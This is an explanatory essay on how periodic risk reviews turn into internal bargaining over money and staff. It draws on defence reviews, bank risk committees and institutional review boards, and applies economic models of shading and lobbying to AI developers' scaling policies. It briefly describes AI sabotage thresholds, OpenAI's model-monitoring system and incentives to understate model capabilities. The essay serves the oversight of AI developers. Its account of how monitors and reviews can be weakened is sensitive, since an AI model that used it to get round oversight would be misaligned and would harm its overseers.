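# How periodic risk reviews turn into bargaining over money and staff, and what this means for AI scaling policies

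## What a risk review decides, and what a scaling policy is

A periodic risk review is a scheduled assessment of an organisation's risks whose findings inform decisions about resources or permissions. Armed forces, banks, universities and hospitals have run such reviews for decades, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have written something similar into their safety policies. The people under review nearly always have a stake in the result, because a finding can reduce their funding or staff, or delay a launch. They often get to comment on findings before they become final.

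### The review cycle

Specialists gather evidence, such as test results, incident logs and forecasts, and draft a finding, often a rating with reasons. The units it affects comment on the draft, and an executive or a committee approves the final text. The outcome then changes budgets and staffing, and determines whether projects can proceed or have to wait. The cycle starts again some months or years later, when everyone involved remembers how the last one went.

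A hospital's reviewers might conclude that its backup power is inadequate. If that finding stands, the engineering department will have a strong claim on next year's money, and the surgeons may have to wait another year for the new scanner they want. Both departments read the draft before the chief executive does, and their comments on the risk assessment are also opening bids for that money. Resource bargaining is this kind of negotiation between units of one organisation, whether over budget, staff, computing power or launch dates.

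Three older institutions have long experience of bargaining over money and staff in risk reviews. In a defence review, a government sets out the threats it expects and the forces it needs to meet them. The best known is the Quadrennial Defense Review, which the US Congress required every four years and the Pentagon published from 1997 to 2014. The armed services helped draft it, the Secretary of Defense approved the result, and the services' future budgets depended on it.

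A bank's risk committee is part of its board of directors. It approves limits on the risks the bank may take and hears from the chief risk officer whether the trading and lending desks have kept within them. At large American banks, it meets at least quarterly. Its decisions can increase or reduce the amount of business a desk may do.

In the United States, the committee that approves research on human subjects before it starts is called an institutional review board. The researcher writes the protocol, and the board approves it, requires changes or rejects it. The board normally reviews studies above minimal risk again at least once a year. Many boards belong to the same university or hospital that employs the researcher. A board gives permission but no money, though when a grant is waiting on approval, permission has much the same effect as funding.

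### Scaling policies at three AI developers

A scaling policy, or frontier safety framework, is a document an AI developer publishes that ties safety measures to model capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and note that regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on these frameworks. Anthropic (2026) nonetheless describes its policy as voluntary.

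The main part of a scaling policy is the capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four. Two cover chemical and biological weapons: one is for models that can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other is for models that can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research and development, and it leaves much to the judgement of the people applying it.

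Anthropic treats that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if AI progress is running, or looks set to run, at double its former rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two normal years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold. Because gains compound, a doubled year would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Staff cannot measure the speed-up directly, so they have to estimate both the current pace and what it would have been without AI help.

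*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Crossing the threshold calls for a set of projects, including ambitious security research and logging of all critical AI development work, but does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but declines to commit to them alone, arguing that if one developer pauses by itself, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

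Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has also kept a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that it grades itself against but does not treat as binding. It wants the list to be a forcing function, meaning a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation prioritise work it would otherwise put off. In explaining why, Anthropic describes its own internal bargaining over resources. It writes that safety work needs cooperation, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company and can conflict with commercial priorities.

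Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. One goal was to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that found at least as many weaknesses as outsiders paid to find them through its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The comparison may well be sound, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result. Williams and Freund had this problem in mind when they complained of a company grading its own homework.

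OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023 and substantially revised in April 2025. It has two threshold levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 text, staff compile separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Reviews are timed to models and have no fixed schedule.

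*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, saying that it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The status of the team that drafts the framework is also unclear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

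Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version, the company's own researchers test its strongest models for early signs that a level is near. Here too, a model reaching a level triggers the review. Staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before the model's general release.

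At all three companies, employees draft and the company's leadership or an internal body approves. Anthropic stands out for promising a full review at set intervals, which makes its policy the most like those of the older institutions. The difference matters because when a review falls due at a launch, an adverse finding holds up a finished product. Anthropic's reports come every three to six months whether or not a launch is near, which should slightly weaken the link between reviews and launches. Some link remains, because the company must also produce a separate risk analysis whenever it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

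### How Anthropic produces a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a scheduled risk assessment called the Risk Report. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model, plus any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports.

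Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft. For each route to catastrophe, they set out what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They must also report noteworthy cases in which practice departed from the previous report. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic disclosed that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also downgraded one of its own verdicts from February.

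The company then asks colleagues to comment on any weak methods, gaps in the analysis or missing evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens next with development and deployment. Because the report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, they receive the estimate of the danger and the case for accepting it in the same document.

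After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that the company briefs regularly on these reports. Normally neither has to consent, but both must when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.

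Anthropic publishes a redacted version and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. The Trust can request an external review, in which people outside the company assess the findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed only one section of the August report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

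The Responsible Scaling Officer's job is unusually broad. The officer approves findings, proposes policy changes together with the chief executive (the board approves them after consulting the Trust), and oversees whether the policy gets sufficient resources. This breadth is useful because an officer with no say over resources may keep reporting problems that nobody pays to fix. But it also means that people inside the company can settle a dispute over findings, policy or resources by conceding something on one of the others, and a reader of the final report would have trouble telling that they had.

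### Bargaining and capture

Bargaining around a review can be legitimate. Knowing that a risk is serious isn't enough to decide how much to spend on it, and the units that would bear the cost know things that the reviewers don't, such as what else the money would buy and whether a cheaper fix exists. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring system samples every token (roughly, every word fragment) that a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% extra computing power. A research team could reasonably ask, for example, whether a version that used less computing power would catch nearly as much.

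A review is captured when its findings or rules follow the interests of those it reviews rather than the evidence. A captured review can still have every comment logged and every signature in place, so the content of the comments is a better guide. If an engineer points out that the testers used an outdated filter, that is evidence, and the finding should change. A manager's objection that the finding would delay a launch may be a good reason to decide differently about the launch, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. In practice people mix the two kinds of comment, often sincerely, and outsiders seldom see the comments at all, so they have to judge the review by what they can see.

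One sign of capture is that findings change with the burden they would place on the drafter. Williams and Freund describe an incentive of this kind in Anthropic's policy before February 2026: crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. This incentive doesn't prove that any finding was distorted, and distortion is hard to infer from later events. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold, but only after it had removed the pause and redefined the threshold. One would expect this sequence if the burden had discouraged the finding, but equally if AI research had sped up a great deal in the meantime. Separating the explanations requires a case in which the burden changed and the evidence didn't, or a second opinion from someone who doesn't bear the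 burden.

Another sign is that an organisation revises its rules just as they are about to bind. These revisions can at least be traced publicly, because developers date each version. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval had run out, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one encouraged rushed testing. The explanation is plausible and the overrun was trivial, so the timing alone proves little. Whether a change loosens or tightens the rules matters more. OpenAI announced its rewrite as evidence was mounting that Astra, then its next model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The timing looks bad, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had met that threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By then OpenAI had already made its expensive monitoring compulsory for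 its most capable training runs.

The remaining sign is that resource shares ignore findings. If reviewers report year after year that a risk is growing, and the unit responsible for it keeps the same share of money and staff, then the organisation is setting its priorities outside the review. AI developers make this hard to check. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, which would have given outsiders something to measure. Instead, the public gets occasional announcements. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports one from 30 November 2026, when chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.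 Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. A hundred people is a lot, but outsiders can't tell whether a review finding led to the move without knowing how many staff stayed where they were or what the safety teams had asked for.

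## Why people shade their findings when resources depend on them

Shading means reporting a risk as higher or lower than one believes it to be, for gain. Economists have several models of why people do this, most of them built for companies in which divisions compete for capital or employees compete for promotion. In these models, shading arises when the people who know the facts also stand to gain or lose from the decision, even if they are no more dishonest than most.

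Milgrom and Roberts (1988) set out this problem in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*. Influence activities are staff's attempts to sway decisions in their own favour, such as by lobbying or choosing which facts to gather and pass on. Some of this is useful, but it also gives decision-makers worse information and takes time away from people's jobs. Often, one department gains a post at another's expense.

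Executives can't credibly promise to ignore lobbying, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) explain in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*. Suppose a company announces that it will promote its most productive worker. When the time comes, it will prefer whoever looks best qualified for the new job, and workers who foresee this will polish their credentials instead of working. Similarly, a hospital's chief executive could declare that the risk review won't affect next year's budget. But if the review finds that the backup power is about to fail, withholding the money would be reckless. The engineers know this, so they still have a reason to try to influence the finding.

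Organisations can make lobbying less rewarding by restricting who takes part in a decision, changing the criteria for making it, or paying people to concentrate on productive work. Milgrom and Roberts found that an efficient organisation would use pay in this way only as a last resort. According to their 1990 chapter, Japanese firms reduced what employees could gain from lobbying by promoting largely on seniority and keeping pay differences small. The drawbacks of such measures are that less qualified people sometimes get key jobs and headquarters misses information it could have used.

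Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends limiting managers' discretion above all where a decision matters a lot to the people affected and little to the organisation. An example is deciding who gets which office, which can be settled by seniority. A risk finding redistributes money, but it also matters a great deal to the organisation, so it is not this kind of decision. A rule that fixed in advance how dangerous something is would also defeat the purpose of assessing it.

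### A contest for 90 posts

Contest theory puts a figure on the effort that a fight over resources can use up. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys models in which each contender's share of a prize depends on its effort relative to everyone else's. Suppose three equally strong teams compete for 90 new posts, and the head of the organisation divides the posts in proportion to the effort each team puts into its case. Measure effort in posts, so that one unit of effort costs a team exactly what one post is worth to it. If a team puts in x and the other two together put in Y, its net gain is:

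90 × x / (x + Y) − x

The team will keep adding effort until one more unit brings in only one more post, which happens when 90Y / (x + Y)² = 1. Because the teams are alike, Y = 2x, so 180x / 9x² = 1 and x = 20. Corchón's general formula for n equal contenders and a prize V is V(n − 1)/n², which also gives 90 × 2/9 = 20.

Each team therefore puts in effort worth 20 posts and receives 30, the same number it would have received from an even split without any effort. Its net gain is only 10 posts. Together, the three teams have put in effort worth 60 posts to divide 90.

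All the teams would gain by agreeing to limit their effort, but such an agreement is hard to keep. If each team held its effort to 5, each would end up 25 ahead. A team that broke the agreement and raised its effort to 20 while the others stayed at 5 would get 60 posts and end up 40 ahead. When every team's effort is 20, no team can gain by changing its own effort alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A team that cut its effort to 10, for example, would get 18 posts and end up 8 ahead instead of 10.

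The numbers in the example depend on the assumptions that lobbying produces nothing of value, that the teams choose their effort at the same time, and that shares are proportional to effort. If shares were instead proportional to the square root of effort, extra lobbying would gain a team less, and each team would spend 10 instead of 20. If six teams competed instead of three, each would spend only 12.5, but the total would rise from 60 to 75. And if the head of the organisation learned something true from the teams' presentations about where the posts were needed, part of the original 60 would not be wasted.

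Equality between the teams matters more. Suppose that lobbying is twice as burdensome for the third team as for its rivals, perhaps because its engineers are bad at it and would have to drop urgent testing. Under Corchón's solution for unequal contenders, which *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) also uses, the third team doesn't lobby at all. Its rivals each put 22.5 units of effort into lobbying and get 45 posts. The posts go to the teams that can lobby more easily, even if the third team has found the most serious risk.

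Inequality also leads some contenders to defend the contest. Corchón points out that when all contenders are equal, everyone would be better off without it. But if there are two contenders and one values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as the other, that contender does better by competing than by accepting half the prize.

People in laboratory contests spend even more than the theory predicts. The median overspend was 72% across the experiments reviewed in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013). At that rate, each of the three teams would spend about 34 to win 30 posts. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in a follow-up with the same main title, note that earlier analyses of 30 experiments found more overspending when there were more contestants. Sheremeta suggests that one reason for overspending may be that people enjoy winning for its own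 sake. A budget round in which everybody gets something has no single winner, so the 72% figure may be too high for it.

### Advice from an interested party

The contest model covers how hard people argue but not what they report. In Crawford and Sobel's model of reporting (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), a better-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In a risk review, the sender is the reviewer and the receiver is the chief executive.

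In the standard worked example, the true risk, m, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reviewer observes it exactly, and the chief executive can't check. After hearing the reviewer's report, the chief executive picks a level of safeguards, y. The chief executive wants safeguards to match the risk and has a loss of (y − m)². The reviewer wants them higher by b, the bias, and has a loss of (y − m − b)². Both know b, there is no penalty for lying, and they deal with each other only once.

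Suppose the reviewer has a bias of 0.05, meaning they want the chief executive to set safeguards for a risk 0.05 higher than the one they see. Even this small disagreement makes precise reports unreliable. If the chief executive believed every number, a reviewer who saw a risk of 0.40 would report 0.45. The chief executive would learn to subtract 0.05, so the reviewer would report 0.50, and so on. Reports can remain credible if the reviewer gives only the broad band the risk falls in and the chief executive sets safeguards for the middle of that band. Moving up a whole band would exaggerate the risk more than most reviewers want.

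Each cut-off must fall where a reviewer would be indifferent between the two neighboring grades. With these losses, each band must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. The three bands have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13 and the cut-offs are near 0.13 and 0.47. For example, a reviewer who sees a risk of 0.47 wants safeguards of 0.52, which is halfway between the 0.30 that would follow from the middle grade and the 0.73 that would follow from the top grade.

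A fourth band won't fit. Even if the lowest had almost no width, the other three would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. In general, N grades are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. At a bias of 0.25, the second band would have to be 1.0 wider than the first, which leaves no room for the first. At that bias or above, the reviewer can communicate nothing to the chief executive.

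In this model, the reviewer's shading deprives the chief executive of detail, though the chief executive's estimates are still right on average. The average squared error would be 0.083 with no advice and is 0.016 with three grades, so a reviewer with a known, modest bias still removes about four fifths of the error. The reviewer is also worse off, with an average loss of 0.018 compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. Both sides would therefore agree to a contract for honest reporting if anyone could enforce it.

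The exact cut-offs depend on the assumptions of evenly spread risks and squared losses. Crawford and Sobel derived the banding itself under more general assumptions, and *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) gives approximate results for small biases in the general model. A more worrying assumption is that the chief executive knows the bias. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about what they need. Members of Congress know that the information may be slanted, but they can't separate rivalry between the services from career ambition or real concern for national security, so they can't work out how much to discount it.

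Many organisations rate risks as low, medium or high because their evidence doesn't support more precise ratings, so coarse grades alone are poor evidence that people are shading their findings.

### Which way the shading goes, and when it pays

Whether people overstate or understate a risk depends on how a high finding would affect their unit. A unit that would gain budget from a threat has a reason to inflate it. For example, an army that reports a growing threat can ask for more brigades. But a unit that would face delay or extra cost has a reason to play the threat down, as a trading desk does when reporting a growing risk could force it to shrink its positions.

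Many units face both effects, and the larger one determines which way they shade their findings. For example, a laboratory might receive $3 million of new safety equipment if reviewers rated it high-risk, but lose $5 million of work while contractors installed it. A high rating would leave the laboratory $2 million worse off, so its managers would be inclined to play the danger down. If headquarters then offered to cover the lost work, a high rating would be worth $3 million, and the managers would be inclined to exaggerate the danger instead, even though the laboratory's safety hadn't changed.

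The advice model adds something less obvious, which is that the direction of the bias determines which of the grades becomes uninformative. With the bias at 0.05, the three grades cover these ranges of true risk:

| Grade | Reviewer who wants more safeguards | Reviewer who wants fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

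When someone gains from a "high" risk rating, their "high" could mean almost anything in the upper half of the scale, but their "low" is precise and believable. The reverse is true of a unit that fears delay. Its "high" deserves immediate attention, while its "low" covers everything from no danger to slightly above the midpoint. Launch decisions usually rest on a product team's assurance that a model is low-risk, which is the vaguest report the team can give.

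Changing the consequences of a finding can reverse the incentive here too. Crossing Anthropic's automated research threshold no longer risks triggering a pause, so its staff have less reason to understate capabilities, and the teams that would run the required security projects have a mild reason to overstate them.

Having a motive doesn't make shading worthwhile, because the reviewer might get caught. For someone who cares only about the money, shading pays when:

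saving > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a unit can avoid a delay that would cost it $10 million by playing down a risk. It has a 20% chance of getting caught, and the penalty would be $30 million. The expected penalty is $6 million, so the unit comes out $4 million ahead on average by shading its findings. The organisation can remove this gain by raising the chance of detection alone above one in three, or the penalty alone above $50 million. The same calculation applies to a unit that inflates a risk, except that the gain is the extra budget.

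An auditor can often show that a rating was wrong, but it is much harder to show that its author knew it was wrong, and few organisations will impose a $30 million penalty for an honest mistake. If only half of the detected cases led to a penalty, the expected cost in the example would fall from $6 million to $3 million.

### Why headquarters drift towards even shares

A chief executive who faces vague findings and heavy lobbying can simply give everyone the same amount. In the contest for 90 posts, a binding announcement of 30 each would have saved effort worth 60 posts. Even splits are also easy to agree on. Milgrom and Roberts note that experimental subjects dividing ten dollars usually settle on half each fairly quickly, and that haggling becomes more likely when what they are dividing is complicated and no split stands out.

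The same chapter describes how pressure for equal treatment harmed a company. Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and planned to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply one pay standard to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its managers and a quarter of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees elsewhere in Tenneco envied the bonuses, though they allow that executives may simply have seen a chance to cut costs.

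*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) models a chief executive who divides an investment budget between a strong division and a weak one. Each division's manager has a fixed amount of time to split between running the division and courting other employers, for example by speaking at conferences. Neglecting the weak division sacrifices less output, so its manager spends more time courting other employers and then needs a better offer to stay.

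The chief executive can make the offer in cash or in investment. Cash comes out of an operating budget the chief executive would rather spend on other things, or reduces the profits that determine the chief executive's own pay. Investing in the wrong division mostly hurts the shareholders instead, so the chief executive prefers to offer investment. It can be taken from the strong division, whose manager is content to run a large and successful business and has no plans to leave. Scharfstein and Stein call this "socialism" in capital allocation, since strong divisions subsidise weak ones.

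How far the budget shifts toward the weak division depends on the chief executive's stake. The return on the last dollar invested in the strong division can exceed the return in the weak one by a factor of at most 1 + γ/φ, where γ is the fraction of output that a division manager personally enjoys and φ is the chief executive's fraction. If both are 5%, the factor is 2. Suppose the strong division is twice as productive and output rises with the square root of investment. The efficient split of $100 million then gives $80 million to the strong division and $20 million to the weak one. At the maximum factor of 2, each gets $50 million, and total output falls by about 5%. A chief executive who bore the whole loss (φ = 100%) would shift the split no further than roughly $78 million and $22 million.

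In the model, subsidies arise only in some cases. Two equally weak divisions get an efficient split, because taking money from one to please the other's manager would create a problem as large as the one it solves. When both divisions are middling, each manager can end up lobbying only because he expects the other to, even though both would be happier if neither did.

Studies of real conglomerates broadly support the theory. Scharfstein and Stein cite work by Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, who found that diversified firms put relatively more money into weak lines of business than stand-alone firms do, especially when the lines differ a lot in prospects. Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* found that this distortion was greater in firms whose managers owned small equity stakes. It also followed 55 conglomerates that later sold their unrelated divisions. After the sales,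 their investment became more like that of stand-alone firms.

Chevalier objected that divisions of conglomerates may differ from stand-alone firms in ways the data don't show. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered this objection by comparing the same divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off. They found that a division's investment responded much less to opportunities before the spin-off. This is a fairly convincing answer, at least for capital budgets.

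Applying this to risk reviews requires a further inference, because a safety team has no market value to compare with its budget. But Scharfstein and Stein think the mechanism is general, and that people inside organisations tend to reward one another with whatever resources they control. On that view, a unit's share depends on what it takes to keep its leaders cooperative, and may hardly change when a review finds that the unit's risk has doubled. Steady shares among armed services or safety teams would fit the theory, but they would also fit if the risks had stayed in proportion.

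### Honest professionals, reputation and repeated dealings

These models assume that people misreport whenever they benefit, which isn't true of many reviewers. An engineer may value accuracy more than next year's budget. The advice model can represent such a person with a small bias, b. Reducing b from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the maximum number of grades from three to ten. Crawford and Sobel's theory therefore allows very informative reviews, provided that the reviewer and the decision-maker want nearly the same thing.

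Even when some reviewers report honestly, the decision-maker has to know which ones do. Suppose half of all reviewers are honest, the other half always report a severe risk, and one risk in five is severe. Out of every 100 reports, 60 will say "severe" and only 20 of those will be true. A chief executive who can't tell the reviewers apart should treat each warning as having a one in three chance of being right, including those from honest reviewers. Some honest reviewers may then start to exaggerate to get a hearing.

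People who report their results honestly can still shade their findings by choosing what to study. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) makes this point with a model in which the sender must spend resources to get information. A sender who would want to hide a fact does better not to learn it, because looking less closely has the same effect and uses fewer resources. The sender in the model passes on everything it knows, but is biased in what it chooses to find out. A reviewer could likewise write a true and complete account of the results without ever having ordered the test most likely to cause trouble, and would need unusual self-awareness to notice doing this.

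Evidence that can't be faked makes it harder to hide bad results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models like Crawford and Sobel's, in which an adviser can say anything, with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. In the second kind of model, if a chief executive knows that a team ran a test and the team won't show the result, she will naturally infer that it was bad, so any team with a better result will show it. She can't infer this if the team might never have run the test, so a record of which tests were run is almost as valuable as the results.

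The loss of reputation adds to the penalty for shading. In the earlier example, a unit could save $10 million by shading and faced a 20% chance of a $30 million penalty. If getting caught would also destroy credibility worth $25 million in later reviews, the expected cost of shading rises to $11 million, which is more than the unit would save. A manager who expects to change jobs next year might value that credibility at only $5 million, which lowers the expected cost to $7 million and leaves a reason to shade.

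For reputation to keep reports honest, events must also expose the bad ones, and with rare disasters they seldom do. Suppose a reviewer believes a plant has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year but reports 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident is about 60% if the true figure is 5% and about 90% if it is 1%, so a quiet decade is only weak evidence about which figure is right. Inflated risks are even harder to expose, because a unit can always credit the quiet years to the money it received. Reputation should therefore discipline forecasts of frequent, measurable losses much better than forecasts of catastrophe.

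A chief executive who has seen many of a unit's reports can estimate its usual slant and correct for it. But people who will deal with each other again can also trade favours. A safety reviewer who needs a product team's engineers next quarter has a reason to be lenient this quarter, even if neither side mentions it. Scharfstein and Stein illustrate such trades with a business school where one professor controls hiring and another assigns teaching. The second can give the first a light timetable in return for hiring the second's favourite candidate. They suggest that splitting authority between two people may improve each decision through specialisation but also create more room for such deals. Taking the budget away from the person who approves the findings could therefore lead that person to bargain with whoever controls it instead.

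## How budget ceilings and consensus drafting shaped defence reviews

Defence reviews provide a long record for testing these models. Between 1989 and 2014, the Pentagon and outside panels completed about a dozen major reviews of the capabilities and size the US armed forces needed. During those years the Soviet Union collapsed, al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington, and China built up a modern military. Yet for most of the period the Army, the Navy (whose budget includes the Marine Corps) and the Air Force kept roughly equal shares of the defence budget.

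In *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, Raphael Cohen (2018) tried to explain why the reviews changed so little. Cohen wrote the study at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, and the Air Force sponsored it. Cohen compared what each review set out to do with what followed, using public documents, press coverage and interviews with former senior officials and congressional staff, but no classified material. Few of the interviewees came from the armed services, so the accounts of who blocked which proposal may lean towards the civilian version of events. The budget figures and cancellation dates are more reliable.

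### The ceiling comes first

Officials usually knew roughly how much money they would have before they began a defence review, although a review is supposed to start with threats, work out what forces would meet them and end with a budget. In 1989, with a new limit on the federal deficit and Congress looking for savings, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer, started designing a smaller military. His plan cut the budget by 10% and the number of units by about 25%. He called it the Base Force to suggest that it was the smallest force the country could safely have, and hoped that it would prevent deeper cuts. The Bottom-Up Review of 1993 nevertheless cut forces well below that level.

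The first Quadrennial Defense Review, in 1997, took the existing budget of about $250 billion as given. The review stated that the country was unlikely to spend significantly more unless the world became markedly more dangerous, and the Secretary of Defense promised a programme the Pentagon could afford.

Officials made large cuts without waiting for the 2006 review's analysis. In December 2004 they took $55 billion out of the services' spending plans, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Four in a Row* (2005) complained. The review formally began in March 2005. That October, while it was still under way, the acting deputy secretary told the services to find another $32 billion, including $8.6 billion from the Air Force. The magazine was defending the F-22 fighter and belongs to an association that lobbies for the Air Force, so its complaint was part of the bargaining, but the sequence of events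 supports it.

By 2014, the law required the review to look 20 years ahead without being limited by the president's budget request, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains in *The 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) and Defense Strategy*. However, Congress had capped defence spending in 2011, and the Pentagon had spent part of 2013 working out what it could do under three different budgets. The Research Service suggested that Congress ask how the Pentagon guarded against a common tendency to shrink the problem, perhaps subconsciously, until it fitted the money available. People who do this believe what they write, so they aren't shading in the economists' sense.

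A budget ceiling is useful because a strategy nobody will pay for is not much help. The plan in the 2014 review needed $115 billion more than the law allowed. In *This QDR Is a Budget Document, Not a Strategy Document*, Schake (2014), a former director of defence strategy at the White House, called it irresponsible not to have written a plan that fitted the ceiling. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee rejected the same review for the opposite reason, that it let low budgets determine the strategy. Both could have accepted a document that described the threats in full and listed the ones the country would leave uncovered, but the drafting process tended to remove such a list.

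### How a draft loses its hard choices

Once the total is fixed, a new task for one service can mean less money for another, so each sends someone to defend its interests. The Army keeps a permanent office for this. The Marine Corps prepared its representative for the 2010 review by posting them to the Secretary's office during the 2006 review, and it gives its representatives direct access to its top general. Officials told Cohen that the Marines were the most effective service in these reviews, and in 2010 they gained an extra amphibious ship. Some former officials thought the Air Force had hurt its case in 2006 by choosing someone too confrontational, although a representative's tact has no bearing on how many ships or aircraft the country needs.

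In 1997, the Secretary's strategy office and the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote the draft. The services and the regional commands then made substantive changes. Hundreds of people took part, and they did most of the work within six to eight weeks. The chairman, General John Shalikashvili, had in effect ruled out major changes to the services' structure, missions or budget shares.

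The drafters considered dropping the rule that the United States should be able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. According to Joint Staff analyses, most of the demand on US forces came from long, low-intensity operations, such as those in the Balkans and over Iraq. But any replacement would have favoured some services over others, and the proposals caused so much infighting that the drafters kept the two-war rule and added smaller operations to it.

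The 2006 review had six panels and 26 subgroups. Officials suggested that the Navy shift towards submarines, the Air Force towards long-range strike and the Army towards training, and that the Marines move away from amphibious warfare. Each proposal would have required a service to give up something it valued, and four-star officers resisted. The Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was near the end of his tenure and didn't insist, so the proposals lapsed. The strategy office also wanted to check whether the budget matched the strategy, but the services resisted that too, because they feared losing control of their money.

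Participants in the 2014 defence review had incentives to slant it in opposite directions. The Joint Staff and the services wanted the situation to look as bleak as possible to win relief from the budget caps. They challenged any assumption that could reduce their resources, such as the idea that some units could fight in one war and then move to a second. In the military's view, the Pentagon's political appointees had the opposite motive, because they didn't want the president to have to admit publicly that the country could no longer fight two wars.

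The Army fought hardest against cuts. Pentagon analysts had suggested an active force of 420,000 or fewer, compared with about 490,000 planned for 2015. General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, disputed one assumption after another, including how many soldiers it would take to secure suspected weapons sites. By some accounts, senior officials feared he would take the dispute to Congress, and the deputy secretary, Ashton Carter, decided the savings weren't worth the fight. The published figure was 440,000 to 450,000. Odierno may well have been right about the weapons sites, but a reader of the review couldn't tell how many of the additional soldiers were due to better estimates and how many to the trouble he could cause.

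The risk ratings were little help. *Defense Planning in a Time of Conflict* (Larson, Eaton and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Army, examined the four reviews from 2001 to 2014. In each one, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs rated the strategy's risk on the condition that enough resources would be available, but nobody specified how much was enough, so the rating was almost impossible to prove wrong. Schake found nothing in the 2014 review about how officials had assessed risk, and accused the Pentagon of using the word "risk" to threaten people who wanted to cut its budget.

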